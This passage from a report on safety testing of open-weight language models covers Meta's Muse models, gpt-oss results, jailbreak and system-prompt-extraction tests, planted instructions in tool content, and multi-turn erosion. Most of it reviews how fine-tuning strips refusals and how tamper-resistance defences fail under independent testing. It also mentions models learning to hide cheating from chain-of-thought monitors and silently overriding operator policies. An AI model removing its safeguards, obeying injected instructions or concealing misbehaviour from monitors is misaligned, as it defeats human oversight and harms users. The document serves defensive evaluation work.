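In 2025 Meta also published its *Frontier AI Framework*, which set rules for what to do when testing revealed a dangerous capability. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta could release a model rated moderate. If a model would give significant help towards a catastrophe, Meta would rate it high and not release it until mitigations had lowered the risk. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, Meta would rate it critical and stop development.

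These rules limit when retraining counts as a fix, because a model rated high-risk needs a mitigation that reduces the risk. Refusal training that attackers can remove would not reduce it for an open release.

In April 2026 Meta replaced these rules with a broader version and added loss of control, the risk that a model given more autonomy will escape the limits people set for it. The new rules cover open releases, access through an API, and closed models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to reviewing them at least once a year.

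At the same time, Meta launched Muse Spark, which was available only through Meta's own services. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as Meta's first AI model without open weights. Meta evaluated the model before launch and published the evidence in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which also covers how the company protects the weights from theft. When Meta updated the model, it published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which has sections on the three catastrophic risks and on how well the model resists attacks.

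### Muse Glimmer: what Meta tested

Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer on August 10, 2026. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) called the release a partial return to Meta's open approach. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and works as an agent, meaning it can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Meta trained it partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, here Muse Spark. Compressed versions run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

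Meta's safety training for Glimmer resembled its safety training for Llama 2. According to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta fine-tuned the model on examples of safe behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to penalise policy violations and reward helpful replies to legitimate requests. The subjects had changed, because an agent can do harm by acting as well as by answering. The examples now covered hidden instructions in material the model reads, the limits on its tools, and when it needs permission. Meta also used synthetic data to teach the model which personal information it should share on a user's behalf.

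The card gives some results for these newer risks:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Qwen 3.6 27B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted-instruction attacks that succeed | 28.4% | 25.6% | 40.3% |
| Privacy violations | 26.4% | 12.1% | 53.4% |
| Coverage on the same privacy test | 64.8% | 53.0% | 66.9% |

More than a quarter of the planted-instruction attacks succeeded against Glimmer, which Meta built to act on people's computers. The privacy test showed the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness. Gemma committed fewer than half as many violations as Glimmer, but it also had lower coverage, meaning it passed on less of the appropriate information. Meta recommends that developers have a person confirm actions that can't be undone.

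The card has no comparable figure for how often Glimmer refuses harmful requests. Meta tested common uses with prompts designed to provoke failures, but on systems that combined Glimmer with input and output filters. As with the Llama 4 tests that included Llama Guard, the results don't show how the model behaves on its own. The files Meta lists for the release contain the model, its compressed versions, an image encoder and a component that speeds up text generation, but no filter.

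Meta decided that Glimmer fell outside its framework's definition of frontier AI because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. It still assessed Glimmer for catastrophic risks, "as a matter of prudence", and rated all three as moderate or lower. Meta based only the chemical and biological rating on tests of Glimmer itself. It inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, reasoning that Glimmer was the weaker model.

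That inference is reasonable if Muse Spark's ratings reflected only what the model could do. It is much less reasonable if they also took into account protections on Meta's servers, because Glimmer runs without them. Glimmer is also only "broadly" weaker than Muse Spark, according to the card, so it could still match the larger model at a particular task.

The chemical and biological tests included questions on scientific knowledge and on what had gone wrong in laboratory work. On VCT, a difficult test of practical virology, Glimmer scored 37.0%, compared with 43.5% for Gemma and 48.0% for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from Moonshot AI. On a test about laboratory protocols, Glimmer scored 80.2%, ahead of both models of its size and close to Kimi K3's 81.9%. Kimi K3 scored higher than Glimmer on all six tests in the card. Meta concluded Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because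 people could already download a more capable model.

### Whether Meta tested a deliberately altered Glimmer

The tests above don't show what Glimmer could do if an attacker trained it further. The model card reports no test on a copy fine-tuned by Meta to comply with harmful requests. It lists safety training, benchmark scores and an evaluation of the obstacles that real attackers would face, and refers readers to the Muse Spark safety report for the methods.

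Meta may have run an adversarial fine-tuning test without reporting it. In a launch statement that IT-Online reprinted, Meta said it had assessed Glimmer "for open-weight release across all relevant categories". That assessment could have included such a test, but the statement doesn't mention one. OpenAI had published results from an adversarial fine-tuning test of gpt-oss a year earlier, so Meta had a precedent for reporting one.

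Meta's comparison with Kimi K3 partly makes up for the missing test. If attackers can already remove the refusals from a more knowledgeable model, removing them from Glimmer gives them little more, even if Glimmer's safety training is easy to undo. The argument is weaker when attackers want to add knowledge, because a 30-billion-parameter model is cheaper to fine-tune and run than a much larger one. A worst-case fine-tuning test could show whether that difference matters.

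On October 15, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters. Meta called it the most powerful open-weight model any US company had released, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Meta also said the model had met the company's release criteria and had received extra safety training because people can modify open weights and run them on their own. But more safety training doesn't by itself make a model resistant to modification.

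Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

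## Checking that a fix holds in the unmodified model

After retraining a model, a developer should first check that the fix works in the model exactly as people will download it. If the model still writes a scam email for an ordinary user, a fraudster can use it without fine-tuning. This check takes less work than simulating an attacker, and it covers everyone who uses the model without changing its weights.

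### New prompts, harmful and harmless

A developer can't confirm a fix by testing the model on the prompts used to train it, because the model may have learned only to recognise those particular requests, not what makes them harmful. The developer should therefore set aside some of the red team's prompts for testing before training begins. It should keep all rewordings of the same attack together, in either the training set or the test set, so that the test doesn't contain near-copies of the training data.

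Prompts set aside in this way still omit any kind of attack missing from the collection they came from. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) examines two datasets, from OpenAI and Nvidia, used to train models on which instruction to follow when two conflict. Both lack conflicts between two complete tasks. For example, a system message might tell the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. A model could pass any test drawn from those datasets without facing such a conflict, so testers also need to write new attacks after the retraining.

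In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on their own dataset and tested it on 16 benchmarks, including some unlike the training data and some from human red-teamers. The average score rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also checked helpfulness, because a model can learn to deal with conflicting instructions by refusing too much.

For the same reason, a violation rate means little without the false refusal rate, and Meta tracked the two together for Llama 3. Kaya (2026) found in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a compressed copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. But the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling jailbreaks from harmless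 requests.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the retrained model refuses all 300 new prompts about fraud. Let *p* be its true violation rate on prompts of this kind. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

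If 300 trials produce no harmful replies, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 harmful replies to a million such requests. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no harmful replies.

Some statistical methods hide this uncertainty. The bootstrap estimates a range by repeatedly resampling the results, and if every result is clean, every resample is clean too. For 0 cases in 250, *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports a bootstrap range of exactly 0 to 0, while another standard method, the Wilson interval, runs up to 1.5%. (The 3/*n* rule gives 1.2%, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.)

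The rule also assumes independent trials, which most red-team tests don't provide. Thirty prompts asked ten times each are not 300 independent trials, and neither are 300 rewordings of one request. The bound applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample, but a determined user will look for prompts where the fix fails.

Graders also make mistakes. In one of Kaya's tests, an automated judge found harm in 21.1% of a model's replies, compared with an estimate of 38.3% from human labels. Many of the disagreements involved replies that hit a length limit just as the model was starting to comply. A developer that limits reply length to save money may therefore record failures as passes.

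A single prompt that used to fail and now passes is also weak evidence. Kaya found that very mild compression changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, although the overall rates hardly changed. The developer should compare rates on the same large set of prompts before and after retraining.

### The conditions an open model will meet

The developer of a hosted model can test the setup it will run, but an open model will run in setups its developer never sees, and the fix may work in some and fail in others.

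The first run should have no system prompt, since people can run the model without one. The next should use a short, ordinary system prompt like one a shop might write for its assistant.

Changing the chat format can make an unmodified model less safe. Chat models are trained on text with special markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it, and people who build their own software sometimes leave these out or get them wrong. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified models with and without their usual format, without attacking them. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, removing the format raised Llama-3.2-3B's violation rate from 12.2% to 35.4%, Qwen-2.5-3B's from 17.7% to 33.9%, and Gemma-2-2B's from 11.6% to 17.8%. Removing only the markers for who was speaking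 raised Qwen's rate even more, to 48.8%.

Users can also change the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts under different combinations. At the highest temperature tested, the verdict on a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time. Requests for copyrighted text caused much of the instability, so the figures are weaker evidence about plainly dangerous requests. Still, one reply per prompt is too few at high temperatures, and Larsen recommends ten when a test mixes temperatures.

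Many people run compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a laptop. Llama's extra caution in Kaya's study came from one 4-bit format. Qwen2.5-3B became less cautious. When the test supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Another 4-bit format, which is very common, made neither model more or less cautious. Kaya studied only three small models, but the results are good reason for developers to test each compressed version they publish against the original. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by post-training gpt-oss with most of the weights already in a compressed format.

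Software can also compress the model's working memory of a conversation, known as the KV cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused about 65% of HarmBench prompts with either its normal cache or a 4-bit cache, but 34.7% with a 2-bit cache. A developer could reasonably test the 4-bit setting and warn people against the 2-bit one.

Tests in other languages need harmless prompts as well as attacks. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) finds that safety training reduces a model's usefulness more in some languages than in others, and that refusals account for only part of the reduction. A developer that counts only refusals will miss answers that have got worse.

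Harmful instructions can also reach a model through tools, in web pages, emails and files. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system's instructions in 84.6% of cases where a user challenged those instructions, but followed the user's instructions in only 69.6% of cases where the challenge came through a tool. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, so they have an interest in finding weaknesses. But the comparison between the two routes matters more here than the exact scores, and models that did well on one route did not always do well on the other.

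No developer can test every combination of these conditions. A workable plan is to run the full set of prompts in the default setup, then a smaller set while changing one condition at a time. The 3/*n* rule applies separately to each condition, so after 50 Swahili trials without a violation, the violation rate in Swahili could still be about 6%, however many English prompts the model has passed.

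### How gpt-oss scored as released

gpt-oss scored much lower on OpenAI's newer, production-style set of forbidden requests than on its older, standard set, and not only for non-violent crime. Each score below is the share of trials the model passed. For the content and jailbreak tests, a pass means that an automated grader found nothing unsafe in the reply.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
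|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit requests, standard set | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.991 |
| Non-violent illicit requests, production-style set | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Violent illicit requests, standard set | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Violent illicit requests, production-style set | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 |
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| System prompt extraction | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |

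On the standard set, gpt-oss-120b scored at least 0.967 in every category. OpenAI acknowledged that this test had become too easy for its recent models and planned to stop publishing it. On the production-style set, where most conversations have several turns, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.692 and 0.967 and beat o4-mini in nine of eleven categories.

The jailbreak test adds known tricks to requests like those in the standard set. gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe replies to about 2% of the non-violent crime prompts in that test, compared with 31% in the production-style conversations. The two tests use different requests, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. But anyone who looked only at the jailbreak score would have missed the model's weakest category.

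OpenAI's tables don't give the number of prompts in each category, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate behind the perfect scores. The card's chapter on default safety also gives no false refusal rate, so readers can't tell how often a model with these good scores refuses legitimate questions.

### When the user keeps asking

Real users can persist for much longer than most tests do. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models, including gpt-oss-20b, against a simulated user. The user was a second copy of the model being tested, instructed to keep pursuing a harmful goal, either specialised medical advice or information on building a weapon. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged every reply.

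| Share of replies judged safe | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The simulated user used no special jailbreak. Its messages generally became milder as the conversation went on, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions, which stay in the conversation, may make later ones more likely, though their experiment can't separate this effect from that of conversation length or repetition.

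The decline is too large and consistent to ignore, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The researchers ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and goal, all from just two opening prompts, so they measured behavior on those prompts precisely but learned little about others. They also relied on one automated judge, which may rate a mild reply late in a conversation as unsafe because of what came before it.

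*SafeMT* (2025) also found that models able to read images gave more harmful replies as dialogues grew longer, and Google's open Gemma-3 models had the sharpest rise between a single prompt and a two-turn conversation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that an attack's success also depends on how many turns and retries the attacker gets and who judges the outcome, which makes results from different tests hard to compare. A developer should publish those details with the score.

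### Relying on a system prompt

In tests of system prompt extraction, gpt-oss-120b revealed its instructions in about one attempt in six (a score of 0.832), compared with less than one in a hundred for o4-mini (0.993). A business that deploys gpt-oss should therefore assume that customers can read the system prompt, and keep passwords and private information out of it.

The business should also expect some customers to get round the prompt, even though gpt-oss resists known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. If a shop tells its assistant never to refund more than £50, the payment software should enforce that limit too.

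Some other open models are much less obedient. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and recorded which one each model followed. Every Qwen model they tested usually followed later instructions over an operator's policy at the start of the system message. When gpt-oss acted on an instruction at all, it usually followed the policy. Most of the conflicts were over harmless matters, such as how to format a name or where to save a file, so the results don't show how often Qwen would abandon a safety rule. But fewer than 3% of the replies checked for mentions of the conflict contained one, so a business might not notice that a model hadn't followed its policy.

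### Why OpenAI left the reasoning alone

OpenAI put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's written reasoning, or chain of thought, because its earlier research found that such pressure can teach a model to hide misbehaviour.

If a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating on a task, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it, and anyone monitoring the reasoning would lose a useful warning. The businesses and researchers who download an open model do this monitoring themselves, and they would struggle to recover the warning once the developer had trained it away.

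The drawback is that the reasoning can contain false statements and unsafe language, and someone running the model at home may see it unfiltered. The model might also work through part of a request in its reasoning and then refuse the request in its answer. A developer that makes the same choice should therefore grade the reasoning and the answers separately and publish both violation rates.

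## How refusal training is undone, and attempts to make it last

A fix can pass every test on the published model and still disappear once somebody fine-tunes that model. Refusal training, the usual fix for a harmful behaviour, is especially prone to this. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals last, but independent testers have found that almost none of the methods they tried can stop a determined attacker. A few do reduce the damage people cause by accident when they customise a model.

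### Why refusals come off cheaply

Refusal training mainly changes when a model uses the knowledge it gained in pretraining. A model that refuses to write a scam email still has the knowledge to write one, so a fraudster only has to make it less likely to refuse. OpenAI relied on this when it trained a private copy of gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests.

A very small change to a model can undo its refusal training. Qi, Wei and colleagues note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that researchers have removed safeguards with a few steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights, or by deleting some of a model's neurons. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal activations, meaning one particular pattern of activity. An attacker can disable that pattern and leave the rest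 of the model working normally.

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. Training on customer letters, for example, rewards the model for writing good letters but doesn't penalise it for losing its ability to refuse. If the training also makes the model more likely to follow instructions, that tendency can extend to harmful requests.

In 2023 and 2024, researchers showed that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, whether deliberately or by accident. Qi and colleagues found that ten harmful prompts with compliant answers were enough to make a model give harmful replies, according to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). They also found that people customising a model could damage its safety without meaning to. Another team undid the safety training of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model using LoRA, a low-compute form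 of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Others removed GPT-4's protections by fine-tuning.

### How developers try to harden a model

The developer has to build any resistance into the weights before release. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen recent methods and found two broad aims. Most try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The rest let it learn the behaviour but try to make the model useless in the process.

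**Simulating attacks.** Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced the best-known example, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Its main training stage repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while preserving its ordinary abilities.
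4. Repeat with other simulated attacks.

Let θ be the model's weights and θ′ the weights of the attacked copy. Methods of this kind minimise a total loss, or penalty:

*L*(θ) = *L*ₒ(θ) + λ*R*(θ′)

*L*ₒ is the penalty for poor answers and missed refusals in the original model, *R* is the penalty for bad behaviour in the attacked copy, and λ sets how much *R* counts. The method's main limitation is that *R* covers only the attacks that the developer simulated. Long attacks also take a lot of compute to simulate, because TAR runs a new one for every update to the original model.

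**Disrupting internal representations.** A model represents what it reads and writes as patterns of activity in its layers. Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2024, train the model so that these patterns break down when it begins to produce something harmful. CRL, a later, related method, pulls the patterns for different harmful prompts close together, which makes it harder for the model to answer any of them in detail. RepNoise pushes the patterns for harmful questions and answers towards random noise.

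In **unlearning**, the developer tries to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. It trains the model to lose the knowledge in a "forget set", such as text on biological weapons, while keeping the knowledge in a "retain set", such as ordinary biology. For weapons knowledge, TAR starts with unlearning and then simulates attacks to make the result last. If unlearning worked, it would be a better fix for the pathogen finding than refusals, which attackers can remove.

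**Self-destruction.** A method called SEAM trains the model so that further training towards harmful answers also reduces its general competence. The attacker may end up with a model that agrees to every request but can do very little.

### Stating the test as a formula

An attacker wants a model that is both compliant and capable, and can try many attacks and keep the best result. A test of tamper resistance should do the same. For a model *M*, let *M*(*a*, *s*) be the model after attack *a* with settings *s*. Let *H* be harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *C* be capability, as a score on some general test. If the attacker will accept a 10% loss of capability, the worst case is:

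*T*(*M*) = max *H*(*M*(*a*, *s*)) over all *a* and *s*, subject to *C*(*M*(*a*, *s*)) ≥ 0.9 × *C*(*M*)

Suppose a model scores 50% on the capability test before any attack. The limit is then 45%. A tester makes three runs:

| Run | Harmfulness | Capability | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 49% | Yes |
| B | 0.78 | 46% | Yes |
| C | 0.93 | 20% | No |

The worst case is 0.78, from run B. Run C produced the most compliant model, but it also damaged the model so badly that it writes gibberish, which is of little use to a fraudster who wants a scam email. Averaging A and B would also be wrong, because an attacker who has B will not use A.

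Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *TAMPERBENCH* why the limit matters in practice. When they chose the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B regardless of capability, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had fallen from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, since each question has ten possible answers.

However, the formula compares the attacked model only with the same model before the attack, so it doesn't penalise a defence that had already damaged the model. The developer also has to compare the defended model with the original.

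### TamperBench: 21 models and nine attacks

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because researchers had been testing their defences with different attacks and scores, which made the results almost impossible to compare. They ran the same test on 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR and circuit breakers.

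The nine attacks fell into four types:

- Two used harmless text, to imitate a customiser who weakens a model by accident. One trained all the weights and the other used LoRA.
- Three trained the model directly on harmful answers: one on all the weights, one with LoRA, and one in French.
- Three used "jailbreak-tuning", which teaches the model to comply when a request comes with a particular trick.
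- One left the weights alone and manipulated the model's internal representation of the prompt.

For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings. The attack on internal representations ran with fixed settings instead, because a search would have taken too much compute. The researchers discarded any run that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%, then kept the most harmful of the rest. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

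The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model, and ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning did nearly as well (0.82 when training all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA), so an attacker doesn't need an unusual method.

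Not all of the 0.74 score measured after attack is due to tampering, since Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any tampering. A low score doesn't always mean strong safeguards. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model refused about as often as the 8-billion-parameter one, but scored lower on average because its harmful answers were of lower quality.

The scores for harmless training measure how badly an accident could go, because they come from the most damaging settings found in the search. A business would choose the settings that produced the best letters, so the damage would usually be less severe.

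The five defended models did little better than the undefended one. After malicious attacks, the circuit-breaker model refused about as rarely as ordinary Llama. CRL's average score against malicious attacks was the same as ordinary Llama's (0.85), though it did better after harmless training (0.26 compared with 0.35). Its designers meant it to withstand hostile prompts and manipulation of the prompt's internal representation, so its failure against fine-tuning is unsurprising.

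TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 but greatly reduced the model's capability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but allowing for that raised TAR's score only to 24%. After malicious attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so the defence had some effect. A second automated grader's scores showed a much larger effect, averaging 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for undefended Llama after malicious attacks. Few developers would accept such a loss of capability for either result.

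Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. No defence resisted all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Brief trials on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct suggested that larger models are no more resistant. After harmful LoRA training, these two scored 0.86 and 0.93, higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

### Thousands of steps, or several hundred

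Designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers test these defences, the best last only several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. TAR's designers claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps. They tested it against 28 attacks and called it the first method to prove robust in such tests.

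Qi and colleagues investigated how such a gap could arise by mostly repeating the original attacks on the published TAR and RepNoise models, changing one detail at a time. TAR's designers had reported that it worked mainly for restricting weapons knowledge and had only a marginal effect on refusals, so Qi and colleagues tested the weapons version. Their study is therefore a fairer test of TAR's main claim than TamperBench, which measures refusals.

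An attack's success can depend on luck. RepNoise's designers tested it with an attack that used the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds they tried, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. TAR failed in a similar way. Before the attacks, the model it defended scored about 25% on a test of hazardous biology, the score expected from guessing. After the most successful of five runs, it scored above 60% for each of the three attacks, close to the original Llama model.

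The original results fell within the range of the repeated runs, so they weren't wrong. But an attacker can try again, and a defence that stops 70% of independent attempts has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of stopping five in a row.

**Software and settings.** Qi and colleagues then ran the same attacks with a widely used training program instead of the designers' own code, and the attacks worked more reliably. A routine change to the training schedule had a similar effect. TAR seems to have relied partly on making the first few steps of an attack unstable, which disrupted the rest of the training. When those steps were stable, the model regained most of the lost knowledge.

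The form of a test's questions can change how well a safeguard appears to work. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology test when asked to pick a letter. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45%, without any fine-tuning. A second version of TAR fixed this but was too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

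TAR's main results averaged all 28 attacks. Twenty of those were variations of one method on one dataset, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. Averaging can hide successful attacks. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two restored it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%, which looks like success for the defence, but an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

Qi and colleagues also doubted that either method had removed any knowledge. If it had, training on unrelated material shouldn't bring it back. But 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions, and the TAR model recovered most of its hazardous biology knowledge after training on the retain set. The TAR result is a little less conclusive, because the retain set contained biology and might have helped the model infer some of what it had lost. The RepNoise result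 is harder to explain that way. A developer that relies on either method to fix the pathogen finding may only hide the knowledge. Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), avoids this problem to the extent that it keeps the model from learning the material.

Limited claims can still be useful despite these findings. Qi and colleagues compare defences to household safes, some of which are certified to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which kinds of training its model's refusals survive, and for how many steps, but it shouldn't claim that nobody can remove them.

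### Have any defences survived independent tests?

Zloczower and colleagues tested defences against prolonged training on harmful examples. They applied six methods separately to each of four models and attacked every defended model at three training speeds, making 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. They also attacked undefended copies for comparison.

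Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs. In most of them it began to rise during the first pass, when it was also rising in the undefended models. On Llama-3.1 at the highest speed, three passes of training erased almost all the difference between the six defended models, which finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one, which finished at 0.528.

One combination withstood the attack: the VAA method kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, at or below 0.069 throughout. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr was much less capable than the undefended one, scoring 0.425 on a set of general questions compared with 0.664. VAA also worked less well on Qwen3, where harmfulness reached 0.363 at the highest speed before falling to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. That drop would have spoiled the model for an attacker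 who ran the attack to the end, though he might have stopped earlier.

The researchers ran each attack only once per training speed, with one dataset, whereas a real attacker could try many more variations. They also had to adapt one of the six methods, which was designed for a different purpose, so its results are weaker evidence about the original design. They didn't test TAR or circuit breakers.

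*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduces PATCHER, a newer method that tries to solve the problem of simulating long attacks. It runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change for many defensive updates. In the paper's own tests, mainly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one attack made an ordinary safety-trained model comply with 56.0% of a set of harmful requests and the PATCHER model with 18.2%. With a different attack dataset, the figures were 76.1% and 71.4%. These results show that the protection depends heavily on the attacker's data, and PATCHER still needs an outside test like the one Qi and colleagues gave TAR.

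Open models also need to resist attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that well-known methods that take few resources and no fine-tuning can get harmful answers from models defended with TAR or SEAM. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that tests of open models should cover manipulation of prompts and internal activations, because a person running a model at home can control both.

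### What it is worth to raise the cost

A safeguard that can't prevent an attack might still make it too expensive for some attackers. An EA Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, roughly estimates that it would take only about $200 of computing to overcome the strongest safeguard it considers, data filtering in a 7-billion-parameter model.

The cost of an attack is also falling. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, then for removing a safeguard to still cost at least *B* after *t* years, it must cost at least *B* × *r*ᵗ today. Suppose a developer wants removal to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years. If only hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year, removal must cost about $27,000 now. If training methods also improve at their recent estimated rate, the combined factor is 4.2 a year, and removal must cost about $740,000 now. The 4.2 is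 a shaky extrapolation, and larger models may cost more to attack, but even $27,000 is more than 100 times $200.

The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch also limits how much protection any safeguard can give, because nobody will pay more than that to remove it, and that cost is falling too. The need for skilled labour may not protect a model for long either, because AI agents can increasingly do the engineering.

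Making refusals more expensive to remove helps more against some harms than others. A small-time fraudster might give up if it cost thousands of dollars, but somebody who can pay for a laboratory to make a pathogen probably wouldn't. And only one attacker has to pay if they publish the altered model. So a developer shouldn't lower its estimate of a severe risk much because an attack would cost a few hundred or even a few thousand dollars.

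Partial resistance is more useful to customisers, who aren't trying to defeat it. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, which is closer to what might happen if a business trained briefly on a dataset containing some bad examples. When they tuned a defence called Booster against that attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. The benefit was much smaller on the base version of Llama-3-8B, where the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. The full-strength LoRA attack still defeated Booster on every model they tried. A developer could reasonably ship such a defence if it reduced capability only slightly, but should describe it as protection against accidents and tell customisers to retest the model's refusals after their own training.

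## Removing hazardous text from the training data

Refusal training only hides dangerous knowledge, such as the pathogen expertise in the invented example. A more lasting fix is to remove the material from the pretraining text so that the next model doesn't learn it.

Most red-team findings don't call for filtering the training data, because filtering doesn't reliably fix tendencies such as toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works better on precise knowledge because a model learns that from a small share of its documents, whereas it can show a tendency without knowing anything in particular.

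### Building a filter

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. To define hazardous text, the researchers used an existing collection of 24,453 documents and a matching set of multiple-choice questions, WMDP-Bio. Both cover biology related to weapons without being dangerous in themselves. A developer with a real red-team finding would have more difficulty defining hazardous text, because much of the relevant biology is also used in medicine.

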